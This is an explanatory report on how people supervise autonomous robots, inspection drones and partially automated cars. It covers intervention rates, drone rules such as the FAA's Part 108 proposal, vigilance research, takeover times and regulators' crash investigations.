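Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) argue in *π∗0.6*, a paper from Physical Intelligence, that corrections alone are not enough, because taking over disrupts the task, experts do not correct consistently, and their corrections do little to make the robot faster. The paper's method, RECAP, also learns from the robot's own attempts. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing. The software then labels an action positive if it led to clearly more progress than the second network predicted, and it always labels human corrections positive. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with their labels, and in deployment it is told to produce positive ones.

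Human corrections give companies a reason to keep people involved that is unrelated to safety. A correction shows the right action in the kind of situation where the current policy fails, and those situations are easiest to find in real workplaces. Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, reports a similar argument from the Chinese manufacturer UBTech, which says every humanoid it deploys supplies data for improving the next ones. A company may therefore be willing to sell robots that still need a lot of help.

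Plus One Robotics rejects the criticism that its operators merely compensate for weak models. It argues that a worn suction cup causes failed picks that retraining won't fix, and that the mix of parcels can change faster than the company can update its software. Both points are plausible, although the company has an interest in selling its operators' time.

### Small errors over many steps

Robots need help with long tasks even when each step is very reliable, because every added step is another chance to fail. If a robot completes each step with probability $p$, it completes all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time.

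| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 61 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 54% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 94% |

The last column corresponds to a real demonstration. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reports that a humanoid from the California company Figure unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions and no human intervention. If each action had succeeded 99% of the time, about half of all attempts would have failed, so one successful video can't show whether the robot could do the job every evening.

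The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot never recovers by itself. If the robot notices nine out of ten of its failures and retries each of those once, with the same 99% chance of success, the 20-step task succeeds about 98% of the time instead of 82%. But one failure can make later steps impossible. In *Recova*, a single misplaced ring or pencil blocked the rest of the task. The recovery skills added 15 percentage points on each of those two tasks, compared with five on each of the mahjong tasks.

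### Long tasks and continuous runs

Amin and colleagues' policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of their tasks, which included making a double espresso within 200 seconds. For assembling cardboard boxes, they collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with human intervention in each of two training rounds. Throughput doubled, and the final policy folded and labelled a box within ten minutes about 90% of the time. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. They state that the system is not fully autonomous, because people still judged the results, intervened and reset the scene during training.

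Most tests give the robot one attempt from a carefully prepared starting position. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from the developer Tommoro Robotics, reports that policies with high success in such tests can deteriorate quickly when the task repeats, because small errors carry over from one cycle to the next. Tommoro therefore ran a humanoid continuously for an hour on a logistics task and measured the average time between interventions:

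$$\text{MTBI} = \frac{T}{K}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the run and $K$ is the number of interventions. An intervention was any time the robot timed out or an operator stopped it, so that it needed outside help to continue. The robot completed 124 tasks, succeeded in 82.7% of its attempts and ran for an average of 137 seconds between interventions. It therefore needed about 26 interventions in the hour, which means someone has to be nearby almost all the time. In the same test, π0.5 completed 19 tasks and needed help every 46 seconds on average. Tommoro ran the comparison itself, on a workflow it had chosen, but its result is more useful than most because it includes the intervention figure.

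Results are better when the robot stays at one familiar station. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports Xiaomi's claim that its humanoid's success rate at supplying nuts on a car production line rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% in July, compared with about 99% for people. Chip.pl calculates that at one cycle every 76 seconds, an eight-hour shift would contain about 379 cycles and almost eight failures, twice as many as a person would have. It adds that the number of interventions and how long each failure took to fix are unknown.

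Unfamiliar places are much harder for robots. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes new to the robots, on chores such as making beds and folding towels. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that Figure trained without its data on human behaviour. At the 56% rate, a household would have to finish or redo nearly half of the chores it gave the robot.

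### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives totals for an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The company's humanoids loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. Their job, which people had planned in advance, was to pick up sheet-metal parts and place them in a fixture for welding. A photograph with Salvador's article shows safety fencing behind the robot, as one would expect near welding machines, but doesn't show how close people were allowed to come. Figure's highlights include an estimate of the robot's steps but no count of interventions.

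Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has worked commercially since 2024 at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, moving plastic totes from wheeled robots to a conveyor. Agility and GXO set up the workflow beforehand, and Agility's software assigns the individual moves. People stay out of Digit's work area while it runs, as they would with a fenced welding cell. Agility announced in late 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at the site, but that total doesn't measure how often staff had to step in.

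At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, 15 Kuavo humanoids load parts at 15 workstations. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that in a year they ran for about 1,000 hours, handled over 60,000 parts and succeeded more than 98% of the time. If 1,000 hours is the total for all the robots, as the number of parts suggests, they averaged less than 70 hours each. A loading cycle takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. The robots could hold the parts steadily only after engineers had put them through about 15,000 practice grasps.

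UBTech admits that its Walker S2 is only 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, according to Jacobs. A person has to change the robot's hands or tools when it moves to a different task. Jacobs also reports that most humanoid deployments in China are still pilots or concept tests.

All of these figures come from the companies that build or use the robots, though Figure has let outsiders watch its humanoids sort packages on livestreams. In an early stream, the robots handled over 22,000 packages in more than 17 hours, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, which notes that the results are still the company's own. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, told reporters that the length of a later run was impressive. But according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, she also observed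 that robots placed some packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and knocked one off the conveyor. Even if the robots never stop, people further down the line may have to correct such mistakes. Howard thought the machines still looked more like a "science project" than a system ready for real logistics.

### Home robots with a remote operator

The American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. NEO is designed to do some chores by itself, and for chores it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee teleoperates it. The owner chooses the chore and the time, and the employee decides how to carry it out. Because people can't be kept away from a robot in their own home, safety depends mainly on the robot being light, soft and fairly weak. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a NEO before the launch, an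 operator controlled it for every task. 1X did not announce what share of chores would need an operator in ordinary use.

Operators of home robots see people's bedrooms, medicines and post, which are more private than the parcels a warehouse operator sees. 1X said that owners would have to approve each session, could mark rooms as off limits and could have the software blur people in the video. These measures restrict what the operator sees during a session, but they help less with recordings, which the company has a strong reason to keep because it can use them to train the next version of the robot.

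Recordings from home robots have leaked before. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that contract workers had posted images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner in private online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The workers had received the images to label them as training data. The households had agreed to data collection but probably did not expect strangers abroad to view and share the pictures. A humanoid with cameras at head height can record far more than a vacuum cleaner, including visitors and children who never agreed to be recorded.

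## Inspection robots and drones: people who set missions and judge findings

An inspection robot has a simpler physical job than a picking robot or a humanoid. It walks or flies to a piece of equipment and takes a measurement, usually without touching anything. If it does this badly, a leak or an overheating bearing may go unnoticed until the equipment breaks. Companies typically let the robot control its own movement, while people choose what to inspect and interpret the results.

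### An inspection round on four legs

Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, usually learns an inspection round by recording it. A technician steers the robot through the plant once with a tablet and stops it at each gauge, pump or valve. At each stop she aims the camera and chooses a check, such as a photograph of a dial, a thermal image of a motor or a sound recording near a compressed-air pipe. She also sets the schedule and the temperature at which a motor counts as too hot. Later she can usually build new rounds from the recorded map without walking the route again.

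The robot then repeats the round by itself. It works out where it is by matching what its sensors detect to landmarks on the map. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, warn that a wrong match can badly distort both the map and the robot's estimate of its position. In a row of identical pumps, for instance, the robot might mistake one pump for the next and record an accurate reading under the wrong one.

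The robot climbs stairs and goes round parked trolleys without anyone approving its steps. If a closed door blocks the way, it can skip the checkpoint and report it as missed. It then walks back to its dock to recharge.

Software compares the new readings with the limits and with earlier rounds. If it flags a motor as 15 degrees hotter than last week, the motor may be failing, carrying a heavier load or standing in the sun. A maintenance engineer looks at the image, checks what the plant was producing at the time and perhaps sends someone to listen to the motor. The engineer, not the robot, then decides whether to order a repair.

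Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a similar division for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. In predictive maintenance, they would have a person supervise the machine and override it if it misreads a physical anomaly. For decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore a failed service, they would require a person's approval before any action. They base this on standards and research into crises, and did not test whether it leads to better decisions.

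The choice of mission depends even more on people. An engineer may add a checkpoint because a bearing failed at another plant, a failure the robot could not learn about from its own map. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a ladder of work that people could delegate to robots, from single actions through tasks and workflows to "standing roles". A recorded round is closest to a task. A robot with the standing role of looking after a pump hall would have to decide which pumps needed attention.

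### What long deployments show

*AutoInspect* (Staniaszek and colleagues, 2024) describes two long trials of Spot by a team led from the University of Oxford. The robot, which carried the team's own sensors and software, worked for 49 days at a robotics test facility and 35 days at the Joint European Torus, a retired fusion reactor near Oxford. At a new site, the team could sometimes start autonomous missions within an hour of arriving. These results are good evidence that a robot can get around a mapped industrial building for weeks, but they don't show how often it would catch a real fault.

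Boston Dynamics, which makes the Spot robot, reports that Spot carried out about 1,800 checks a week on packaging lines at AB InBev's brewery in Leuven, Belgium. It found nearly 150 anomalies in its first six months, or roughly one per 310 checks. The published figures do not include false alarms or the faults that Spot missed, so they can't show how accurate the checks were.

When faults are this rare, even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alarms. For example, a robot might make 1,000 checks, three of which involve a real fault. If its software catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of healthy readings, it will flag an average of 2.7 real faults and about 20 healthy readings, so about one alarm in eight is real. If engineers make the software less sensitive, so that it catches 70% of faults and flags 0.5% of healthy readings, about three alarms in ten are real, but the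 software misses an average of nearly one of the three faults.

Someone has to sort these alarms, and a robot that inspects more often produces more of them. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that a continuous stream of alerts can overwhelm operators and delay their response. General-purpose AI models could probably do some of the sorting, especially if they had access to maintenance records. A company would still need to find out how many real faults the model dismissed, which takes a long time when only a few faults occur each month.

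### A drone in a box

A docked drone is kept in a weatherproof box at a substation or beside a pipeline. Before its first inspection, a person marks the towers on a map, sets the height and the distance from the wires, and chooses the camera angles. When an inspection is due, the software checks the wind and the battery, the lid opens, and the drone takes off. It holds its course against gusts, keeps its distance from the line, photographs each insulator and returns to the box to charge. A remote operator can usually tell it to pause or return early.

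Software then checks the images for cracked insulators, missing pins or branches too close to a wire. An inspector reviews what it flags, because a dark line on an insulator may be a crack or just dirt. An engineer decides whether a crew should go out tonight or next month. That decision also depends on facts the images don't show, such as whether the line supplies a hospital and whether the company can switch it off.

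A drone inspecting a gas pipeline may carry a methane sensor. A high reading could mean a leak, but it could also come from routine venting at a compressor station or from a nearby cattle farm. The operator might decide to send the drone back for a second pass upwind, which it would fly by itself.

### Flight beyond visual line of sight

Most commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules, which normally requires the crew to keep the drone in sight. Inspecting a pipeline, which can run for hundreds of miles, would then mean driving a crew along it. Flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) avoids that but leaves no one nearby to spot an approaching helicopter.

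Companies have so far needed individual waivers to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). A pipeline operator may need 20 of them to keep inspecting, according to Pilot Institute, a drone-training company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a standard set of rules, called Part 108, in August 2025. Under the proposal, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, from access-controlled sites and in areas the agency had approved. The operator would also need adequate radio coverage and a procedure for when it loses contact with the drone.

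A provision for "shielded" operations would help inspection flights. The aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that drones could fly within 50 feet of structures such as power lines and pipelines without further authorisation, if the owner agrees. Crewed aircraft seldom fly that close to these structures, so the risk of a collision is much lower there. The provision constrains the drone's surroundings, much as a fence does for a welding arm.

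The most disputed part of the proposal is its right-of-way rules. Drones would yield to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. Away from airports, busy airspace and the most crowded areas, aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones. More than half of the comments in the first round addressed these rules, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The FAA reopened comments on them until February 2026.

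The rule is still not final, and its details could change. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that it has been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and that the FAA has a statutory deadline of 7 December. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said at an industry event that the published version was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

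### A supervisor and a coordinator, but no pilot

Part 108 would require commercial operators to fill two positions. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. A *flight coordinator* would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep a flight safe. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. The agency explains in the proposal's preamble that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous (quoted in DroneXL, 2025).

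According to Pilot Institute, the flight coordinator would need at least five hours of supervised experience with the specific model of drone, and another five hours every 12 months to stay current. She would need to recognise trouble and choose a response, but not to be good with a joystick. The drone would have to remain stable in bad weather or after an equipment failure.

Many operators object to this. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports their concern that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and could not fly the aircraft directly. A skilled pilot might save a drone whose navigation fails beside a tower, but one who sees only a delayed video feed might make things worse, and nobody can hand-fly several drones at once. The objection is strongest for companies that fly one drone at a time around complicated structures and already have experienced pilots.

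According to Nilsson's summary, a coordinator may not have more aircraft than she can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per person, but the manufacturer would have to publish a ratio of aircraft to coordinators, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. Emergency conditions matter because a storm could force every drone to land at once, even if each had needed almost no attention until then.

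A separate limit applies to fleet size. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a company with a permit, the simpler of the two kinds of authorisation, could use up to 25 drones for surveying. Surveying includes inspection, but the limit does not mean that one coordinator could oversee all 25 drones. A company that wanted a larger fleet could apply for an operating certificate, which would involve closer FAA scrutiny and a formal safety management system.

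The European Union's 2018 aviation regulation uses the term "remote pilot" both for someone who flies a drone manually and for someone who monitors its automatic flight and remains able to change its course at any time. One of the EU's standard scenarios allows flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) over a controlled, sparsely populated area, up to one kilometre from the pilot, or two kilometres if observers watch the airspace. Without observers, the drone has to follow a pre-programmed path whenever the pilot can't see it. To fly farther, an operator generally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment.

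The two jobs may differ less in practice than in title, because an American coordinator who orders a drone to hold or return home also changes its course. But the EU defines a remote pilot partly by the ability to intervene, whereas the FAA relies more on the automation and on the company that operates the drone.

### Why people drove the robots at Fukushima

Operators sometimes choose not to use a robot's autonomous functions. After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, robots went into the reactor buildings to look for damage and measure radiation. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) reports that responders used pure teleoperation although the robots had various autonomous capabilities. The paper attributes this to a lack of trust in autonomous systems, which it describes as typical of industries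 where mistakes have severe consequences.

Teleoperation was hard on operators. Plant workers drove the robots after only brief training, often for many hours in protective suits and sometimes while their radiation alarms were sounding. Fatigue and poor visibility had already caused operating mistakes in 2001, when rescuers sent robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center. Direct human control is therefore not necessarily safer.

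Chiou and colleagues give two other reasons why teleoperation persists at disaster sites. The surroundings are unstructured and may change, so a map from before an explosion can be wrong about which corridors are open. People also have to make judgements from incomplete information, such as whether a victim is still alive or whether a risky move is worth making.

Mistakes can also be irreversible. The Japanese robot Quince trailed a communication cable because tests at a similar plant had indicated that radio would be unreliable inside the reactor buildings. On its sixth mission, in October 2011, the cable failed and Quince was stuck on the third floor of the Unit 2 building, where radiation made recovery too dangerous. Zilberstein calls this kind of situation a dead end. The loss supports giving robots some autonomy, because one that could retrace its route without a signal might have got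 out. But a robot that chose its own path could also have snagged the cable sooner.

Fukushima's operators still control the most delicate work remotely. In August 2024 the plant's owner, TEPCO, halted its first attempt to retrieve melted fuel from Unit 2 because workers had assembled the retrieval device's push pipes in the wrong order. A camera failure caused another delay. Autonomous navigation would not have prevented either problem. In November the device brought out a sample of about 0.7 grams.

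The fusion reactor near Oxford shows that radiation alone doesn't rule out autonomy. Staniaszek and colleagues could map the building beforehand, and people could reach the robot if it got stuck. Robots have since coped with less orderly places. In the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research competition held in an underground cavern in 2021, the winning team's robots explored largely by themselves under one human supervisor. The team found 23 of 40 hidden objects in an hour. The supervisor reviewed the robots' detections before reporting them, because each team could submit only a limited number of reports. Missing a crack in a reactor could be far more serious than losing a point for a missed object.

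Operators can switch between driving a robot remotely and letting it drive itself during a mission. In experiments modelled on disaster response, Chiou and colleagues found that people navigated better when they could switch modes than when they had only one. In simulation, results improved further and operators' workload fell when software could also switch modes. With a real robot, however, the operator and the software sometimes competed for control. Taking control away from an operator who already distrusts the robot is unlikely to increase her trust in it.

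## Cars that need an attentive driver

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and corrects mistakes. She can't pause the car on a motorway to work out what's wrong, as a drone coordinator usually can by telling the drone to hover. If the car drifts towards a barrier, she may have only a second or two to notice, perhaps after an hour with nothing to correct.

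### What the car plans and what the driver has to catch

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the best-known Level 2 system. Tesla started rolling out version 15 in the United States on 21 November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual from before that release, states that FSD works on any type of road, including residential streets. The driver enters a destination and picks a speed profile, from "Sloth", which stays under the speed limit, to "Mad Max", which drives fast and changes lanes often. Neural networks then use camera images to choose lanes, turns, path and speed.

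FSD doesn't need the driver's approval to change lanes, but the driver can cancel a lane change with the indicator or take over by braking or steering. This is on-the-loop supervision, since the driver chooses the destination and can override almost everything the car does to get there.

To override the car in time, the driver has to follow the traffic and anticipate how the car will respond. The manual warns that she may need to step in on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. It also tells her never to assume that the car will stop or continue at an intersection. She knows whether she is about to brake for a red light when she is driving, but when FSD is driving she has to infer this from how the car slows down. The longer she waits to be sure, the less distance she has left to stop. Version 15 shows arrows for its planned turns, which may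 help, but she has to look away from the road to see them.

General Motors' Super Cruise operates in a much narrower range of surroundings. It steers hands-free only on roads GM has mapped in advance, mostly divided highways, where the car meets few pedestrians and no oncoming traffic. A light bar on the steering wheel glows green while the system is steering. The driver still has to watch the road, but for fewer kinds of mistakes.

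### How the car checks that someone is watching

A car can't measure attention directly, so it measures signs of it. A sensor in the steering column detects the small force of a hand on the wheel, but a driver can apply that force while reading a message, and some people have imitated it by hanging a weight on the wheel. A camera can estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, but it can't determine whether she has understood what she is looking at.

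Tesla relied mainly on steering force until 2024, when it switched to the cabin camera. The car now asks for a slight turn of the wheel only when the camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly. The manual describes how the warnings escalate:

1. If the driver repeatedly looks away or uses a handheld phone, the car displays a reminder, which disappears once she watches the road again.
2. If she ignores the reminders, the car gives a series of stronger warnings, including sounds.
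3. If she ignores those too, the car records a "strikeout" and disables FSD for the rest of the drive.
4. If she still doesn't steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

Tesla suspends a driver's access to FSD for a week after five strikeouts. But it forgives a strikeout if the driver goes three and a half days without another, so someone who ignored every warning once every four days would never be suspended.

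Super Cruise escalates in a similar way. An infrared camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the light bar flashes green and then red if she looks away for too long. If she doesn't respond, the car stops and contacts an adviser at GM's OnStar service.

Regulators and manufacturers disagree about how strict the monitoring should be. Version 15 is less strict in the faster speed profiles, where the driver generally has less time to react. In the Netherlands, where FSD is called Tesla Assisted Driving, the vehicle authority approved a stricter version in November 2026. According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, this version warns drivers earlier, counts distraction during a manoeuvre as a full violation and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 US states, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief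 executive, told shareholders in late 2025 that the company would soon effectively let drivers text while using FSD.

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, rated 11 of 14 monitoring systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The same year it published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla with the older Autopilot system for a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles. Over time they got better at responding before the warnings escalated, but that doesn't mean they learned to pay attention.

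### Why it is hard to watch a machine that rarely fails

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which was mainly about industrial control rooms. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails. The skill this requires fades without practice, and an operator who has only been watching may not know enough about the current state of the process to act quickly.

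The operator's other task is to notice that something has gone wrong. Bainbridge cited evidence that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm could detect the problem instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

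Drivers have some advantages over control-room operators. Most still drive some trips themselves, which keeps their skills up, and the view through a windscreen is more interesting than a dial. But an operator may have minutes to diagnose a fault and usually has formal training for it, whereas Tesla asks its customers to read a notice on the screen.

Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiments on vigilance in the 1940s because wartime radar operators were missing signals. He asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and respond whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. In 2018 Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton found a similar decline in a simulated automated car. Over 40 minutes, people detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly. They also found the monitoring demanding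 and stressful.

People may watch even less carefully once they are used to a system. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers for a month. By the end, those who drove a Volvo with partial automation were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the study lasted long enough for habits to form, unlike most laboratory studies.

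Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, until it approached a stationary car or a rubbish bag and didn't react. Twenty-one people hit the object although they were looking at it, many apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera system that checks only gaze would have classified these drivers as attentive until impact.

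### How long it takes to take over

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The average across 520 group means was 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. The fastest group averaged 0.7 seconds and the slowest nearly 20. People took longer if they were holding a device or had been looking away from the road, and were faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised. Individual drivers vary more than this, because these figures are based on group averages.

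In a study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to take back control at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. Drivers with nothing else to do took a median of about 4.6 seconds, with a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Those who had been reading took a median of about 6.1 seconds, with a range of 3.2 to 21 seconds. The longest times were probably partly due to drivers having no reason to hurry.

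Drivers who take over quickly can still respond poorly. Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those given five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer as steadily as usual.

An illustrative example shows why a second or two matters. A car is travelling at 30 m/s, about 67 mph, when its driver first has reason to brake for a stationary queue 120 m ahead. If she takes 3 seconds to respond, the car travels 90 m before she brakes. At a hard but realistic deceleration of 7 m/s², it needs another 64 m to stop, so it hits the queue.

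| Response time (illustrative) | Distance before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 45 m | Stops about 11 m short of the queue |
| 2 s | 60 m | Hits the queue at about 28 km/h |
| 3 s | 90 m | Hits the queue at about 79 km/h |
| 4 s | 120 m | Hits the queue at 108 km/h without braking |

The average driver in Zhang's review would have a serious crash here, and a slower driver might not brake at all. Designers therefore need to know how long the slowest drivers take to respond, which the mean doesn't show.

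Takeover studies may also make Level 2 systems look safer than they are. They normally measure the driver's response time from the car's alert, but a Level 2 car may not detect its own mistake. The driver then has to notice the problem herself before she can begin to respond.

### Level 3 and the ten-second request

At Level 3, the car has to detect when the driver must take over and alert them in time. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, sets the main international rules for such cars on motorways. It covers roads where the two directions of traffic are physically separated and pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

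The driver may look away from the road, but she has to stay in her seat with her belt on and be available to take over. The car checks that she is available through signs such as eye movements or use of the controls. If she seems to have fallen asleep, the car warns her, and if she doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it prompts her to take over.

The regulation calls this request a "transition demand". The car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request begins, and it must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car turns on its hazard lights and comes to a stop. It can begin stopping sooner if it has a severe fault.

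Ten seconds is much longer than most of the average takeover times, but Eriksson and Stanton's slowest drivers would have needed longer. Britain's transport department has questioned whether ten seconds is enough. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 m in that time, so it can't hand over every hazard its sensors detect. It has to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. The ten seconds are for problems the car can anticipate, such as the end of the motorway or the start of heavy rain.

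Few people have bought a Level 3 car. Honda released the first one, a version of its Legend, in Japan in 2021, but leased out only about 100. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later in the United States. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes Drive Pilot as the only system above Level 2 available to American consumers, and only on certain roads in California and Nevada. But *Handelsblatt*, a German business newspaper, reported in January 2026 that Mercedes would leave it out of the revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs.

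The low demand isn't surprising. For its first few years, Drive Pilot cost thousands of euros extra and let drivers look away from the road, but it worked mostly in slow motorway traffic and good weather. Cheaper Level 2 systems steered at full speed on far more roads. A Level 3 car also needs backup steering and braking, because the driver may not be ready to take over, and its manufacturer takes on more of the responsibility for crashes.

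### What the crash records show

Insurers' data show little sign that partial automation prevents crashes. In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. The studies found no convincing benefit beyond that of simpler crash-prevention features. IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. By contrast, earlier IIHS research found that automatic emergency braking cuts police-reported rear-end crashes by about half. The 2024 studies covered older and simpler systems than FSD, so they don't show how safe FSD version 15 is.

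The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has more direct evidence on attention from an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in 2024. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge, NHTSA found that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the crash. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their driver warnings.

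NHTSA is currently investigating whether even an attentive driver would have had a fair chance to intervene when FSD made a mistake. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an inquiry into 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, in which cars ran red lights, entered lanes of oncoming traffic or committed other violations. Some cars apparently stopped at a red light and then drove into the intersection. That would surprise a reasonable driver, who might relax a little once the car had correctly stopped. Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made changes.

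By December 2025 NHTSA was looking at 62 complaints, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (2026). The agency gave Tesla until late February to answer its questions, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records a further partial extension in March.

A separate investigation concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect that its view had deteriorated, gave no alert until immediately before impact, or both. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million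 vehicles.

This failure resembles a problem Bainbridge described, in which nobody monitors the alarm itself. The driver relies on the car to warn her when its cameras can't see well enough. If it doesn't, her first sign of trouble may be the vehicle ahead. In several of these crashes, FSD also failed to track that vehicle.

The counts are probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA opened another inquiry with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) because Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, note that redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records.

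A report that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash, and sometimes it isn't certain that the system was on. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed his account. If he was right, both the car's hazard detection and its driver monitoring failed.

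### Could supervised driving still be safer?

People also crash without any automation, often because they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. A car that never gets tired could prevent many of those crashes, even if its driver supervises it badly. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) describes a car on FSD that braked halfway across an intersection when another driver ran a stop sign. The owner had expected the other car to stop and believed he would have crashed if he had been driving. After a long test, the car-review company Edmunds judged that FSD drives better than a typical 16-year-old beginner, but said its main drawback was that it needs supervision.

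Tesla's figures are the main statistical support for this argument. Its October 2026 report for North America gives about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, compared with 660,000 for the average US driver. Tesla bases its claim that FSD is nine times safer than a human on this comparison. But the same report gives 2.0 million miles for Teslas that people drive themselves with the active safety features on, so the advantage over similar cars is only about threefold.

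The remaining threefold difference may not be due to FSD. Drivers can leave it off on roads where they don't trust it, which adds the hardest miles to the manual total. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, so it would leave out a crash if the driver took over earlier than that. Nobody outside the company has audited the figures, and Reuters has alleged that Tesla's methods overstate the system's safety.

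An owner also can't tell from experience whether the system is a safer driver than she is. At 12,000 miles a year, she would need about 500 years to cover 6 million miles. She could therefore go years without a crash even if the system is more dangerous than she is, and that may lead her to watch it less closely.

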